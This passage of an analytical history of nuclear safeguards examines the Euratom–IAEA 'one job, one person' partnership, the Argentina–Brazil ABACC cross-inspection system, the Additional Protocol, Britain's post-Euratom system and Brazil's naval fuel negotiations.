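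The IAEA used some of the inspectors' time in the newly independent states of the former Soviet Union, where it was beginning to apply safeguards. Operators also benefited, because they no longer received conflicting requests from two inspectorates. In return, they had to send more precise information in advance about production and shipments so that the inspectorates could plan their visits.

By 1997 the agreement covered 13 EU states, and the two organisations had worked under the partnership for five years. Euratom judged the partnership favourably. Szymanski's IAEA paper reports that the new approach significantly reduced both organisations' inspection effort, but gives no figures for Euratom's share.

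Euratom could save less in any case, because it still had to carry out its own treaty duties, which the partnership kept separate from the joint work. In 2010 its 150 inspectors spent about 4,000 days on inspections, some 60% of them in Britain and France. The IAEA inspected only certain installations in those two countries, so Euratom did much of this work alone.

### Independence without a second measurement

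The 1973 agreement requires independent measurements, but under "one job, one person" the IAEA can use a weight that a Euratom inspector recorded with no IAEA inspector present. In June 1992 Blix warned the IAEA's Board that, while member states would probably accept a genuine partnership, arrangements "tantamount to a delegation of our safeguards tasks" would be unacceptable. He said the IAEA needed access to all necessary information and had to be able to reach its own conclusions.

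Thorstensen and Chitumbo argue that the partnership met this condition because the IAEA still carried out every activity its own criteria required. But they don't quite resolve the difficulty of whether an activity still counts as the IAEA's when a Euratom inspector does it.

However, the old arrangements were less independent than they looked. An IAEA inspector who watches a colleague weigh a drum can confirm the reading but learns little about whether the scale is accurate. Remeasuring a few drums on the IAEA's own scale provides better evidence than watching every weighing. The 1973 agreement already allowed this kind of selective checking. The Commission had to tell the IAEA in advance how many items of each type it planned to inspect, so that the IAEA could decide when to attend, and the two sides had to agree on how to choose random samples.

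The timing of the IAEA's checks matters as much as their number. Suppose the IAEA repeats one in ten of Euratom's measurements, choosing them at random only after Euratom has committed to its results. A Euratom inspector who falsifies one result at each of six visits a year then faces a 47% chance of detection in the first year and 72% over two years. If he knows beforehand which measurements the IAEA will repeat, he can falsify the others without risk. Even with random selection after the fact, an inspector who needs to falsify only one result faces just a 10% chance of detection, so the IAEA would have to check the most important measurements much more often.

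Shared laboratories and instruments create a different risk, even when everyone is honest. If both organisations rely on one laboratory, they share its errors, which would show up as disagreements if a second laboratory analysed samples of the same material. The IAEA can check for such errors by submitting samples whose composition it already knows, and the agreement gives it the right to have its own standard samples analysed. The test works best if the laboratory cannot tell these samples from ordinary ones.

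Euratom's case rests more on institutions. Szymanski points out that the Commission employs its inspectors directly, so they do not depend on their home governments, and that the Court of Justice can enforce the treaty. He thinks the IAEA should consider this when it decides how far to use a regional body's findings. These features make it harder for one European government to influence an inspection in its own plants, but they are a weaker answer to the Soviet complaint of 1967 that Europeans were inspecting themselves.

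There is also disagreement about whether the rule works in both directions. In the reactor scheme of the 1990s, the single inspector could come from either organisation. Mildenstein, writing in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's bulletin, warns that applying the rule fully without Euratom's involvement would be legally complex, because the 1973 agreement rests on cooperation between Euratom and the IAEA. On her reading, the IAEA cannot simply take over a job and send Euratom the result.

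Each of these four writers worked for one of the two inspectorates, so none was a neutral judge of the partnership. The two IAEA officials' criticism of the earlier arrangements is easier to trust because it reflects badly on their own organisation. Their evidence that the new approach saved effort is also fairly solid, since they give figures for particular plants and mention the shutdowns. The claim that the IAEA's conclusions remained as reliable as before has much less support, because inspection days measure only effort, and none of the writers says how often quality control found a discrepancy or how large a falsification it would have missed.

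Thorstensen and Chitumbo thought the IAEA could extend parts of the approach to other regions if the regional partner had the technical capability. Euratom had more than 30 years' experience, analytical laboratories, and staff who could calibrate instruments and check seals. A new regional body would have to develop or borrow these before the IAEA could safely use its results.

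## 1980 to 1994: Argentina and Brazil agree to inspect each other

Unlike Euratom's founders, who were allies, Argentina and Brazil were rivals in the 1970s, and their militaries had plans for a war against each other. Both had stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they considered discriminatory. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, was not in force for either country.

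IAEA inspectors visited some plants in both countries, mainly those with imported equipment or fuel. But Argentina and Brazil were also developing uranium enrichment on their own, partly in secret, and no agreement required them to let inspectors see it. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, and the same technology can make both reactor fuel and weapons material.

### From a river dispute to a common inspectorate

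Argentina and Brazil's worst quarrel of the 1970s was over the water of the Paraná river, where Brazil was building the Itaipu dam a few miles from the Argentine border. Argentina had plans for a dam of its own. The two military governments and Paraguay settled the dispute in 1979. In May 1980 João Figueiredo became the first Brazilian president to visit Argentina in more than four decades, and the two countries signed a nuclear cooperation agreement. They agreed to exchange information, materials and products, but neither gave up the option of building a bomb.

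In 1983 Argentina told Brazil, and then the public, that it could enrich uranium at Pilcaniyeu, a plant in Patagonia. Elected civilians then replaced the generals, Raúl Alfonsín in Argentina that December and José Sarney in Brazil in 1985. The two presidents met at Foz do Iguaçu in November 1985, declared their nuclear programmes peaceful and set up a joint working group. Argentina wanted mutual inspection sooner than Brazil did.

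Press reports then revealed shafts at Cachimbo, a Brazilian air force site in the Amazon region, that looked suitable for a nuclear test. Brazil's government denied until 1990 that they were meant for one. Argentine officials already knew about the site and kept talking to Brazil anyway.

In July 1987 Sarney toured Pilcaniyeu, which Argentina had never opened to the public. Later that year he wrote to tell Alfonsín that Brazil, too, could enrich uranium. Alfonsín visited the Brazilian plant at Aramar, in São Paulo state, in April 1988, and the working group became a permanent committee. The presidents' visits ended the secrecy about where the plants were and made it harder for either country's armed forces to object when technical staff asked to visit too. They were no substitute for safeguards, because they involved no measurements.

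Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, the next presidents of Argentina and Brazil, announced a common accounting system in November 1990. On 18 July 1991, in Guadalajara, Mexico, the two countries signed the agreement that created ABACC. They promised to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and not to test, make or acquire nuclear weapons. They also gave up "peaceful nuclear explosions", which are intended for jobs such as digging canals but use devices that are hard to distinguish from bombs. Argentina had been asking Brazil since the early 1980s to join it in renouncing these explosions.

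### Why the two countries cooperated

The return of democracy, the most familiar explanation, came too late to explain the 1980 agreement. Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler (2015) stress in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* that the two countries began to draw closer under military dictatorships, before they had much trade or many other ties with each other.

Democracy helps to explain the visits. Alfonsín wanted international commitments that would help him control the armed forces. In Brazil the army, navy and air force each had a nuclear laboratory and budget, and by opening a plant to a foreign president Sarney showed that he was in charge of it. Both governments were also short of money, and their finance ministries had come to see the nuclear programmes as an obstacle to foreign investment.

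American pressure pushed Argentina and Brazil together, though it also encouraged them to develop enrichment by themselves. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter persuaded West Germany to withhold enrichment and reprocessing technology from Brazil, and a 1978 American law blocked nuclear exports to countries without full safeguards. Argentina was in a similar dispute with the United States. According to *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* (Spektor, 2015), officers and diplomats in both countries saw cooperation as protection against these demands.

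Some American involvement was more constructive. In August 1977 Paul Findley, a Republican congressman from Illinois, travelled to both capitals and proposed that the two countries inspect each other outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Brazil's foreign ministry rejected the plan at once, but Argentine officials liked it and raised versions of it for years. The US government gradually came to support mutual inspection and later helped pay for training.

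The two countries' nuclear engineers had known one another for longer than their presidents had. Many had trained together in Europe or the United States, and they met regularly at conferences. Spektor reports, partly from anecdotal evidence, that neither country's scientists seriously expected the other country to build a weapon. These contacts probably explain why the two sides could agree on the technical details once their governments wanted a deal, but they went back decades, so they cannot explain why cooperation took off in 1980.

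The evidence suggests that different causes mattered at different stages. Shared resentment of American policy and the end of the river dispute made the 1980 agreement possible. The civilian presidents opened the plants, and their successors, who wanted investment and access to foreign technology, accepted inspection.

It is harder to establish how much the countries had feared each other. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) concluded that their political rivalry "never developed into a nuclear rivalry in the first place", based on declassified documents and three days of discussion in Rio de Janeiro with former officials from both countries. But Mallea and colleagues, who edited the transcript, warn that the participants tended to give a smoother account than the documents do. Officials in both countries have a reason to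 do this, because a success story helps them resist demands for further inspection.

The CIA, however, thought at the time that both countries had strong incentives to build weapons, and a 1984 paper from Brazil's National Security Council listed nuclear explosives among the aims of the secret programme, though it called them peaceful. Spektor argues that supporters of a bomb never gained control of Brazilian policy, but adds that documents on the programme are scarce. It seems safer to say that neither government expected its neighbour to have a bomb soon than that neither worried about the possibility.

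### How ABACC inspects

ABACC runs the Common System of Accounting and Control, which covers all nuclear material in both countries. The basic rules are in an annex to the 1991 agreement, so the two governments can change them only by amending the agreement. ABACC's governing commission can update the more detailed procedures, and each plant has its own manual.

The commission has four members, two from each country. It oversees a secretariat in Rio de Janeiro. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the secretariat has twelve officers, six of each nationality, and eleven support staff. An Argentine and a Brazilian alternate each year as its head.

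The inspectors work in their own country's nuclear industry, and ABACC calls them up for particular missions to inspect plants in the other country. In 2024 it had 47 Argentines and 53 Brazilians on its list and used 55 of them.

Suppose ABACC sends two Argentine engineers to a Brazilian fuel plant. They go first to Rio, where the secretariat gives them figures for the stock at the last inspection and the changes reported since then, along with a sampling plan. At the plant they make the usual checks of records, material and seals. They then write a detailed report with their own conclusions, because they will soon be back at their regular jobs. The secretariat reviews the report and tells Brazil's national authority the result.

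This arrangement gives the inspectors a good reason to be thorough, because their own country would suffer most if the neighbour were cheating. It also avoids the self-inspection that Soviet diplomats had complained about in Europe. ABACC officers told the historian Christopher Dunlap that their inspectors sometimes know the technology of the plants they visit better than IAEA inspectors do (*ABACC to the future*, 2022).

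But an engineer inspecting the other country's facilities may also be tempted to go easy on them, hoping its inspectors will do the same in return. Cross-inspection also offers outsiders no protection if the two governments cheat together. For both reasons, the IAEA's inspections matter to the arrangement's credibility.

ABACC's reports give a fairly consistent picture of its workload:

| Year | Inspections and design visits | Inspector-days, including preparation and reporting | Nuclear material samples | ABACC cameras in use |
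|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 184 | 889 | 34 | 34 |
| 2023 | About 167 | 874 | 42 | 39 |
| 2024 | 173 | About 1,200 | 49 | 47 |

The 2020 and 2023 figures come from two papers by ABACC's own officers, *30 years of ABACC* (Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues) and *Three Decades of ABACC* (Gonzalez, de Araujo and colleagues, 2024). For 2025, ABACC reports 119 inspections, not counting design visits, with 98 inspectors on its list and 75 facilities under safeguards.

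The inspectors ABACC used in 2024 spent only 543 of their inspector-days on inspection itself, or about ten each, so regular training matters more than it would for full-time staff. Brazil had a third of the facilities but accounted for 71% of the 543 days, partly because the transfer of used fuel from the Angra 2 reactor to dry storage kept inspectors there almost continuously from April to September. Brazil also received 15 of the year's 17 unannounced inspections.

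Dunlap puts ABACC's annual budget at about $5 million, which Argentina and Brazil share equally. ABACC has no laboratories of its own and uses existing ones in both countries, so a Brazilian sample may go to an Argentine laboratory. The system probably costs more than its budget, because it depends on people and laboratories that the two countries maintain for other purposes. Even so, a new regional body would not need a large permanent staff if it could borrow people from its members' existing nuclear industries.

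### The Quadripartite Agreement

On 13 December 1991, a day after the Guadalajara agreement took effect, Argentina, Brazil and ABACC signed a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. This Quadripartite Agreement came into force on 4 March 1994. It covers all nuclear material in both countries, including material they had previously kept outside IAEA safeguards.

Much of the *1991 Agreement between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil …* (Centre for International Law, 1991) resembles Euratom's 1973 agreement. The IAEA has the same duty to verify independently, and ABACC sends it the same kinds of stock report and a report on every inspection under the agreement. The IAEA must also treat ABACC no less favourably than any regional system of comparable independence and technical quality, which in practice means Euratom.

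ABACC's Protocol improves on Euratom's 1973 Protocol mainly in how inspectors work in the plants. The 1973 text largely confined IAEA inspectors to observation, and Euratom and the IAEA took almost two decades to replace that arrangement. ABACC's Protocol requires ABACC and the IAEA to reach independent conclusions but to work jointly wherever feasible, so ABACC could begin with joint work. The four parties signed the Protocol four months before Euratom and the IAEA agreed on their New Partnership Approach.

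For example, inspectors might choose ten drums at random from a store of 200. Under the Protocol, ABACC and the IAEA sample the same ten drums at the same time. The operator opens ten drums instead of twenty, and each organisation gets a sample it can have analysed separately. Comparing the two results may reveal an error by either laboratory. This saves less labour than "one job, one person", since both organisations may still send inspectors, but it preserves a second measurement.

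The organisations also share equipment. In 2024, ABACC owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries' plants. Marzo and colleagues count about forty sets of common procedures for using such equipment jointly, and both organisations audit plants' records with software that ABACC developed. In December 2025, six inspectors from each organisation took a course together on Brazil's enrichment plants (ABACC, 2025).

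A Liaison Committee reviews the arrangements, as in Europe, but this one includes representatives of the member states. It held its 24th meeting in Rio de Janeiro on 3 November 2026.

Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Neither needed a new safeguards agreement, because the IAEA accepted that the Quadripartite Agreement, which both countries had agreed to several years earlier, already met the treaty's inspection requirements.

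ABACC concluded in its 2024 report that both countries had kept their commitments. As with Euratom, the published figures measure the inspectors' effort and do not show how large a theft they would have missed.

### Sanctions and national authorities

ABACC lacks the direct power over firms that Euratom demonstrated in the Lingen case. If a Brazilian company lost a box of uranium pellets, ABACC's secretariat would investigate. If it could not resolve the discrepancy, it would report an anomaly to the commission, which would inform Brazil's government. The government would then have to correct the problem and deal with the company under Brazilian law.

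If a state itself breaks the agreement, the commission informs both governments, and the offender must remedy the breach. The main pressure on it at this stage is that its neighbour knows about the breach. NTI, an American non-profit concerned with nuclear risks, notes in its profile of ABACC that stronger action would require taking the case through the IAEA to the UN Security Council.

The national authorities also play a much larger part than they do in Europe, where operators report directly to the European Commission. In Argentina and Brazil, operators keep the records, the states report to ABACC, and ABACC reports to the IAEA. Marzo and colleagues write that ABACC "should not be misinterpreted as a binational safeguards authority", because each country has kept its own authority.

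This lets a dishonest government change the figures before ABACC sees them. ABACC's inspectors could discover the change by checking the operator's original records, but they would need physical measurements if the operator were helping the government. ABACC can stay small, however, because the national authorities do much of the routine work. Argentina and Brazil had also spent two decades resisting outside control of their nuclear programmes, and they probably would not have accepted a regional body with power over their firms.

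### Did ABACC build trust or record it?

Dunlap writes that ABACC created the trust the two countries needed to commit firmly to forgoing nuclear weapons. The dates fit at first sight, since both countries brought the Treaty of Tlatelolco into force in 1994 and then joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

But the two governments signed the agreement that let the IAEA into all their plants in December 1991, and ABACC made its first inspections in 1992. Experience of ABACC's inspections therefore cannot have persuaded them to sign. Most of the earlier signs of trust also came too soon to be results of those inspections. Argentina shared news of its enrichment program with Brazil in 1983, its military academies had stopped teaching that Brazil was the most likely enemy by 1984, and the presidents toured each other's plants in 1987 and 1988.

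ABACC's own officers gave Dunlap an account that supports the opposite view. Sonia Fernández Moreno, an Argentine director, said that confidence grew first among engineers and technicians and then spread up to political leaders. The Wilson Center's summary of *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation*, the oral history it published, gives more credit to Sarney and Alfonsín, who "took a leap of faith" in deciding to trust each other, though in both accounts the trust came before the inspectorate.

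ABACC is more than a record of good relations. Argentina and Brazil would hardly have paid for more than 3,500 inspections by 2024 if they had trusted each other completely. Spektor argues that the arrangements have managed mutual suspicion without removing it. He cites a 2009 American diplomatic cable in which Argentine officials discussed what they would do if Brazil left ABACC or developed a nuclear weapons capacity. They said they would demonstrate their own technology without building a bomb, perhaps with a nuclear-powered icebreaker. Some Argentines have also opposed the IAEA's Additional Protocol for fear that it would make ABACC redundant and they would lose their view into Brazil's programme.

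Spektor's interpretation fits the evidence best. The two governments needed some trust to create ABACC, and its inspections let later governments check whether that trust was still justified. When Brazil expanded its nuclear plans in the 2000s, Argentina was concerned but did not begin a weapons programme. ABACC may have contributed to that restraint, but so may trade, personal ties and Brazil's shortage of money, and nobody can separate their effects with a single case.

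The order of events matters for other regions. Fernández and her Brazilian colleague Orpet Peixoto told Dunlap that ABACC had required compatible technical systems, political and military confidence, and a willingness to accept strict inspection. Peixoto thought parts of the model might work even in the Middle East, but Fernández was more doubtful because few rivals have engineers who already trust one another.

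## 1997 to 2026: the search for undeclared activity and the limits of regional bodies

Euratom and ABACC inspectors start from a declaration and check whether it is true. By the time ABACC began inspections in 1992, Iraq had shown how much this method can miss.

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. IAEA inspectors regularly checked its declared reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found it where it was supposed to be. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council found a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. The programme relied on uranium and equipment that Iraq had not declared, and some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the earlier inspectors had no routine right to enter.

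In such cases, the IAEA could already request a special inspection outside the routine locations under its standard agreements, including the 1973 agreement with Euratom. Governments resisted this right because it is so broad, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's bulletin, and the IAEA has rarely used it. A request also sounds like an accusation. In 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites in North Korea after its samples had contradicted the country's account of its plutonium. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

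In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that routinely gives inspectors more information and wider access. Each state can choose whether to add it to its existing safeguards agreement.

### What the Additional Protocol adds

Under the Protocol, a state declares much more than its nuclear material. It describes research on the fuel cycle, even when it uses no uranium, and lists the buildings on its nuclear sites, its uranium mines, its factories for certain equipment, its exports of that equipment and its plans for the next ten years.

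Suppose a firm makes rotor tubes for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Its factory holds no uranium, so it does not appear in any material balance. Under the Additional Protocol, the state must declare the factory and the scale of its work. If the factory makes 2,000 tubes a year and the country's declared enrichment plant installs 500, inspectors can ask where the other 1,500 went.

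The Protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access" to any place on a nuclear site, to closed-down plants and to the other locations a state has declared. They usually give 24 hours' notice. If they are already on a site for an inspection, they can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases, even if they have found nothing wrong.

Enrichment sheds tiny particles that are very hard to clean up. Inspectors can collect them by wiping surfaces with a cloth, then send the dust to a laboratory. A cube of uranium oxide a thousandth of a millimetre across contains some 25 billion uranium atoms, enough for a laboratory to measure the share of uranium-235. If an operator has declared that a plant never enriched uranium above 5% and a particle turns out to be enriched to 60%, the operator has to explain it. The explanation may be innocent, since particles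 can arrive on second-hand equipment.

The IAEA can ask to take such samples at places the state has not declared. A state that cannot let inspectors in must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them at a nearby location or by other means. Inspectors cannot search a country at will, so they get an idea of where to look by comparing the state's declarations with trade records, scientific papers and satellite images.

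The extra evidence changes what the IAEA can conclude. In a state with only a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA can conclude that the *declared* nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. If the Protocol is also in force and the evidence is good enough, it can conclude that *all* the state's nuclear material did.

### Euratom becomes an "information broker"

The Protocol for Euratom's members without nuclear weapons took effect on 30 April 2004, the day before ten more countries joined the EU. It divides the new declarations between the governments and the Community, meaning Euratom as a legal body, for which the Commission acts. Mildenstein sets out the division:

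| Who declares | What |
|---|---|
| Member state | Fuel-cycle research without nuclear material; activities at nuclear facilities that bear on safeguards; the manufacture of listed equipment; trade in such equipment; ten-year plans |
| Community | Uranium mines and plants that concentrate uranium or thorium ore; raw material not yet suitable for fuel or enrichment; material exempt from safeguards |
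| Both | Buildings on nuclear sites; certain waste that is no longer under safeguards; answers to the IAEA's follow-up questions |

The Community reports mostly on nuclear material, which it has tracked since the 1950s. Most of the information that could reveal a hidden programme comes from national governments. If a German firm makes centrifuge parts, for example, the German government declares the factory, which the Commission's uranium accounts do not cover.

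Mildenstein concludes that the Community is a "mere information broker" between governments and the IAEA, because it takes no active part in the IAEA's checks under the Protocol. Some governments have asked the Commission to handle declarations for them, including some on matters that involve no nuclear material, but she thinks Euratom's role remains fairly subordinate. The Liaison Committee also had to admit representatives of the member states.

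She leaves open whether Euratom could do more under its own treaty. A lawyer could argue that the Community's general task of preventing diversion, together with its inspectors' broad right of access, authorizes Euratom to look for undeclared material. But the treaty's drafters did not design it mainly to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons.

The wider reading seems reasonable for uranium that a firm has hidden, since the firm has a duty to report it. That reading is much harder to extend to a workshop that makes centrifuge parts but has no nuclear material. Euratom's practice is narrower still. The bulletin reports that Euratom does not routinely use environmental analysis to look for undeclared activity, though the bulletin's source for this is a 1997 study.

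### Short-notice inspections and the state-level approach

The Protocol also affected the ordinary inspections that Euratom and the IAEA shared. If the IAEA concludes that a state has no undeclared material or activities, it can relax some of its routine checks. For example, extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel requires a chemical plant, so if the IAEA is confident that the country has no secret one, it can check the fuel less often. In Europe, the IAEA cut back visits such as the quarterly ones at reactors and made more use of random inspections at short notice.

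This saved work but made the partnership harder to run. Euratom must take part in the short-notice random inspections, but the IAEA announces them only 24 to 48 hours ahead, so Euratom keeps inspectors on standby. The system works only if the IAEA gives Euratom some extra information beforehand. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's bulletin, Euratom counted 82 unannounced or short-notice inspections in 2020 and 62 in 2021. Some were joint visits at the IAEA's request. The IAEA carried out a few unannounced inspections alone, without telling the Commission in advance.

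Both organisations have a reasonable case. A surprise inspection works better when fewer people know about it, and having to notify Luxembourg first adds a possible leak. But the 1973 agreement gives the Commission general control over the timing of inspections, and Euratom cannot share a job under "one job, one person" if it does not know about it. Mildenstein describes the law and practice on this point as still uncertain in 2026.

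The state-level approach raises a more basic difficulty, because under it the IAEA could treat identical fuel plants in two countries differently. The agency plans its work for each country as a whole. Its analysts work out the technical routes by which that country could obtain material for a weapon and concentrate on the steps that matter most. Low-enriched fuel is a step closer to a bomb in a country that has an enrichment plant than in one that does not.

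For Euratom, the two plants are part of one system under one law. The IAEA's plans for each country are internal documents, not agreements with the Commission, while the 1992 partnership depends on procedures the two organisations agreed for each type of plant. Mildenstein thinks the two methods can coexist, but that the organisations will have to revise some of these procedures. She also wants the Commission to check that different treatment of member states does not become discrimination.

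Argentina and Brazil had objections too. A 2016 analysis from the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, describes a heated debate at the IAEA from 2012. Brazil asked how the IAEA would use intelligence from other governments, and it considered factors such as a state's "level of cooperation" too subjective. In 2014 the IAEA answered that the approach created no new rights or duties and would not replace the Additional Protocol. It also said its analysis would rest on technical methods, not on guesses about a government's intentions. This met Brazil's main concerns, though it continued to watch how the IAEA applied the approach. Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador and now head of the IAEA, said in 2016 that the agency's communication with states had improved but could be better still.

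### Unrecorded material in Portugal

In one case the IAEA's new access and Euratom's old powers worked well together. Mildenstein reports that IAEA inspectors used complementary access in an EU country and found nuclear material that was not in the accounts. The operator had reported it as used up, released to the environment or transferred to waste, but it was still on the site, poorly stored.

A material balance cannot reveal this kind of error. A false record of waste leaving the facility, like a false shipping figure, makes the books agree with the stocktake even if the uranium is in a cupboard down the corridor. Finding it requires a physical search.

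The IAEA took no enforcement action against the country. The Commission followed up the information and issued a warning to the operator, the nuclear research centre of the Instituto Superior Técnico in Portugal. According to the published summary of the European Commission's *Commission Decision (Euratom) 2021/1802* (2021), the centre had not given the Commission a correct and complete description of its installation in time. It had also failed to keep accounts that could produce a full inventory. The Commission ordered it to put this right as soon as possible and to report within three months on what it had done. (The IAEA's part in the case comes from Mildenstein's article, not from the summary.)

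Mildenstein presents the case as proof that the two systems complement each other. She is right about enforcement, because the IAEA has no power to discipline a research centre. But the case reflects less well on Euratom as an inspectorate, because the IAEA found the problem even though Euratom's inspectors specialise in accounting and already had a right of access to all places with nuclear material. Mildenstein doubts that anyone would call it diversion, and the details are not public, so the case is little guide to how Euratom would perform against someone trying to hide something.

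On 6 July 2025, a new safeguards regulation replaced the 2005 one. It extends reporting duties to more of the people who handle nuclear material, including those who run disposal sites or dismantle old plants. Operators must consider safeguards from the design stage, and the amount they report depends more on how useful their material would be for a weapon. These changes should make it harder for old material to drop out of the accounts, but they do not give Euratom a new role in looking for secret factories. In its explanation of the draft, the European Commission (2023) described the supervision of nuclear material as an exclusive competence of the Community. Most of what the Additional Protocol added lies outside that competence.

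### What Britain had to rebuild

In March 2017 Britain gave notice that it would leave Euratom along with the EU. It left on 31 January 2020, and Euratom safeguards continued there until the end of that year. Britain had nuclear weapons and one of the world's oldest nuclear industries, but for decades its civil operators had reported to Euratom in Luxembourg and European inspectors had checked them, so it had to build its own safeguards system in less than four years.

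The government gave the task to the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which already regulated safety and security at nuclear sites. The office had to recruit and train safeguards inspectors. It also needed a computer system to turn operators' reports into the reports that the IAEA expects. Parliament provided the legal powers in the Nuclear Safeguards Act 2018. Under the withdrawal agreement, Britain took over Euratom's safeguards equipment at British sites and had to pay for it.

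Britain needed new agreements just as much. Its safeguards agreement and Additional Protocol with the IAEA included Euratom as a party, so Britain signed replacements in June 2018. The United States, Canada and Australia had supplied Britain under agreements with Euratom, so Britain negotiated its own with each of them. It also updated an existing agreement with Japan. Finally, it needed an agreement with Euratom itself. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's bulletin now lists Britain among nine outside countries that have nuclear cooperation agreements with Euratom.

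Most of the British nuclear industry carried on as before, since operators already measured their material and kept accounts in Euratom's format. But Britain lacked a national inspectorate to oversee them. A state that relies on a regional inspectorate for decades does not maintain its own, and its trade agreements may also depend on the regional body.

A smaller country leaving Euratom would have far less material to inspect than Britain. But Britain, as a nuclear-weapon state, accepts IAEA safeguards voluntarily, whereas Spain or Belgium would have to accept them from the day they left and would need a comprehensive agreement with the IAEA ready by then. Britain's exit also depended on cooperation from everyone involved, so it is poor evidence for how a government would manage if it left in a quarrel or to avoid inspection.

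### Why Argentina and Brazil have not adopted the Protocol

As of December 2026, neither Argentina nor Brazil has an Additional Protocol in force, so the IAEA can conclude only that their declared material has stayed in peaceful use.

*The NSG Decision on Sensitive Nuclear Transfers*, by Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, describes several Brazilian objections to the Additional Protocol. Brazil considers the Protocol discriminatory because countries without nuclear weapons would accept more intrusive checks while the nuclear-weapon states fail to keep their promise to disarm. It also expects extra costs and regulations that would hold back its nuclear industry, and it argues that inspections by a neighbour already provide more assurance than an ordinary safeguards agreement.

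The Carnegie Endowment thinks both countries worry less about disarmament than about rich countries using non-proliferation as a reason to deny them technology, as the United States did in the 1970s and 1980s. The treatment of India probably made the rules look less fair. India has nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but in 2008 it obtained an exemption that opened up nuclear trade. India's Additional Protocol, which the IAEA approved a year later, covers information on exports and gives inspectors no complementary access.

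One can support disarmament without sharing Brazil's position. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which tracks the treaty banning nuclear weapons, recommends that Brazil ratify the treaty and bring an Additional Protocol into force.

Argentina has more reason than Brazil to accept the Protocol, because its nuclear industry depends more on exports and would benefit from foreign confidence. Advisers to Mauricio Macri, who became president in December 2015, favoured accepting it. In March 2016 Grupo Convergencia, a group of Argentine academics and security specialists, objected that if Argentina accepted it alone, it would end the system the two countries had built over 25 years. Both governments would rather act together, so either one can delay the other.

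Europe's experience suggests that this fear is exaggerated but has some basis. Euratom still checks nuclear material more than twenty years after its Protocol took effect, but the IAEA and national governments do most of the work on undeclared activity. ABACC could suffer the same loss of standing. The Carnegie analysis suggests avoiding this by giving ABACC its own authority to check for undeclared material and activities. Argentina and Brazil would first have to agree to open many more places to each other's engineers, and Brazil's military sites would be the hardest to include.

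### The Nuclear Suppliers Group's compromise

The dispute over the Protocol affected nuclear trade. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a body of exporting countries that agree on common rules for nuclear sales. Its guidelines are not legally binding, as Arms Control Today's *NSG Revises Rules on Sensitive Exports* notes, but members generally expect one another to follow them. For years the guidelines called only for suppliers to "exercise restraint" in selling technology for enriching uranium or for reprocessing (extracting plutonium from used fuel).

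Many members wanted to make the Additional Protocol a condition of such sales. Argentina and Brazil, also members, could block the change because the group decides by consensus. In June 2011, after seven years of talks, the 46 governments agreed on a text at Noordwijk in the Netherlands. The buyer must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol "or, pending this," must apply suitable safeguards together with the IAEA, including a regional accounting and control arrangement approved by the IAEA's Board. The drafters allowed for a regional body without naming it, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty had done for Euratom.

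Brazil's foreign ministry said that the group had recognised ABACC's safeguards as "an alternative criterion to the Additional Protocol", but the group's chairman, Piet de Klerk, said that the Protocol was the norm for sensitive exports. The words "pending this" in the text support de Klerk, since they make sense only if the Protocol is to follow. But the text sets no deadline, and Brazil has been able to treat a temporary arrangement as a lasting one.

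Before the group made its decision, a May 2011 article from the Carnegie Endowment argued that an arrangement such as ABACC "can in no way meet the objective" of the Protocol and that the guidelines must not treat it as a substitute.

Jonas and colleagues agree with much of this but defend the decision. Their article is of some use as a guide to what the suppliers meant, because one of them, the American official Goorevich, chaired the group's consultative body. They point out that ABACC is an organisation that checks declared material, whereas the Protocol is a set of legal rights to look beyond that material. In their view, only the IAEA can provide the assurance that other countries expect, and only if it can use all its methods. But the suppliers had to decide only the narrower question of whether Argentina or Brazil would misuse equipment bought from another country. They could take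 into account the neighbours' mutual inspections and a record of almost twenty years without serious problems. Both countries could also enrich uranium already, so a sale would not give them a new ability.

This defence is fair for the exported plant itself, since ABACC and the IAEA would both inspect it. It is weaker for knowledge, because engineers who learn to run an imported enrichment plant might be able to build a better one somewhere else, and ABACC has no special right to search for a second plant. The suppliers were in effect relying on their general confidence in the two governments. Jonas and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangements deal with undeclared activity only indirectly, and they doubt that the group would extend the same trust to a new regional body with no history.

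### Fuel for Brazil's submarine

Brazil's navy has been working for decades on a nuclear-powered submarine with conventional weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid this, but the fuel would spend years inside a military vessel, and the navy does not want inspectors to see the reactor's design or learn where the submarine goes.

Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement lets a state use safeguarded material to power a submarine, or to run a prototype of its reactor, if it first agrees with the IAEA on "special procedures". These apply only while the material is being used for that purpose. During this time, the state must promise not to make weapons from the material and must keep the IAEA informed of its total amount and composition.

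A hypothetical reactor core with 500 kg of uranium enriched to 15% would contain 75 kg of uranium-235, which is one significant quantity for low-enriched uranium. A small fleet with spare fuel would hold several times as much.

The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) gives the official history of the talks. Brazil told the IAEA in December 2021 that it wanted to begin them and submitted a proposal on 25 May 2022. Discussions with the IAEA and ABACC started the next day. That autumn, IAEA officials visited some of the plants and presented their own ideas for verifying the fuel without revealing secrets. The three sides met four more times between May 2023 and November 2024.

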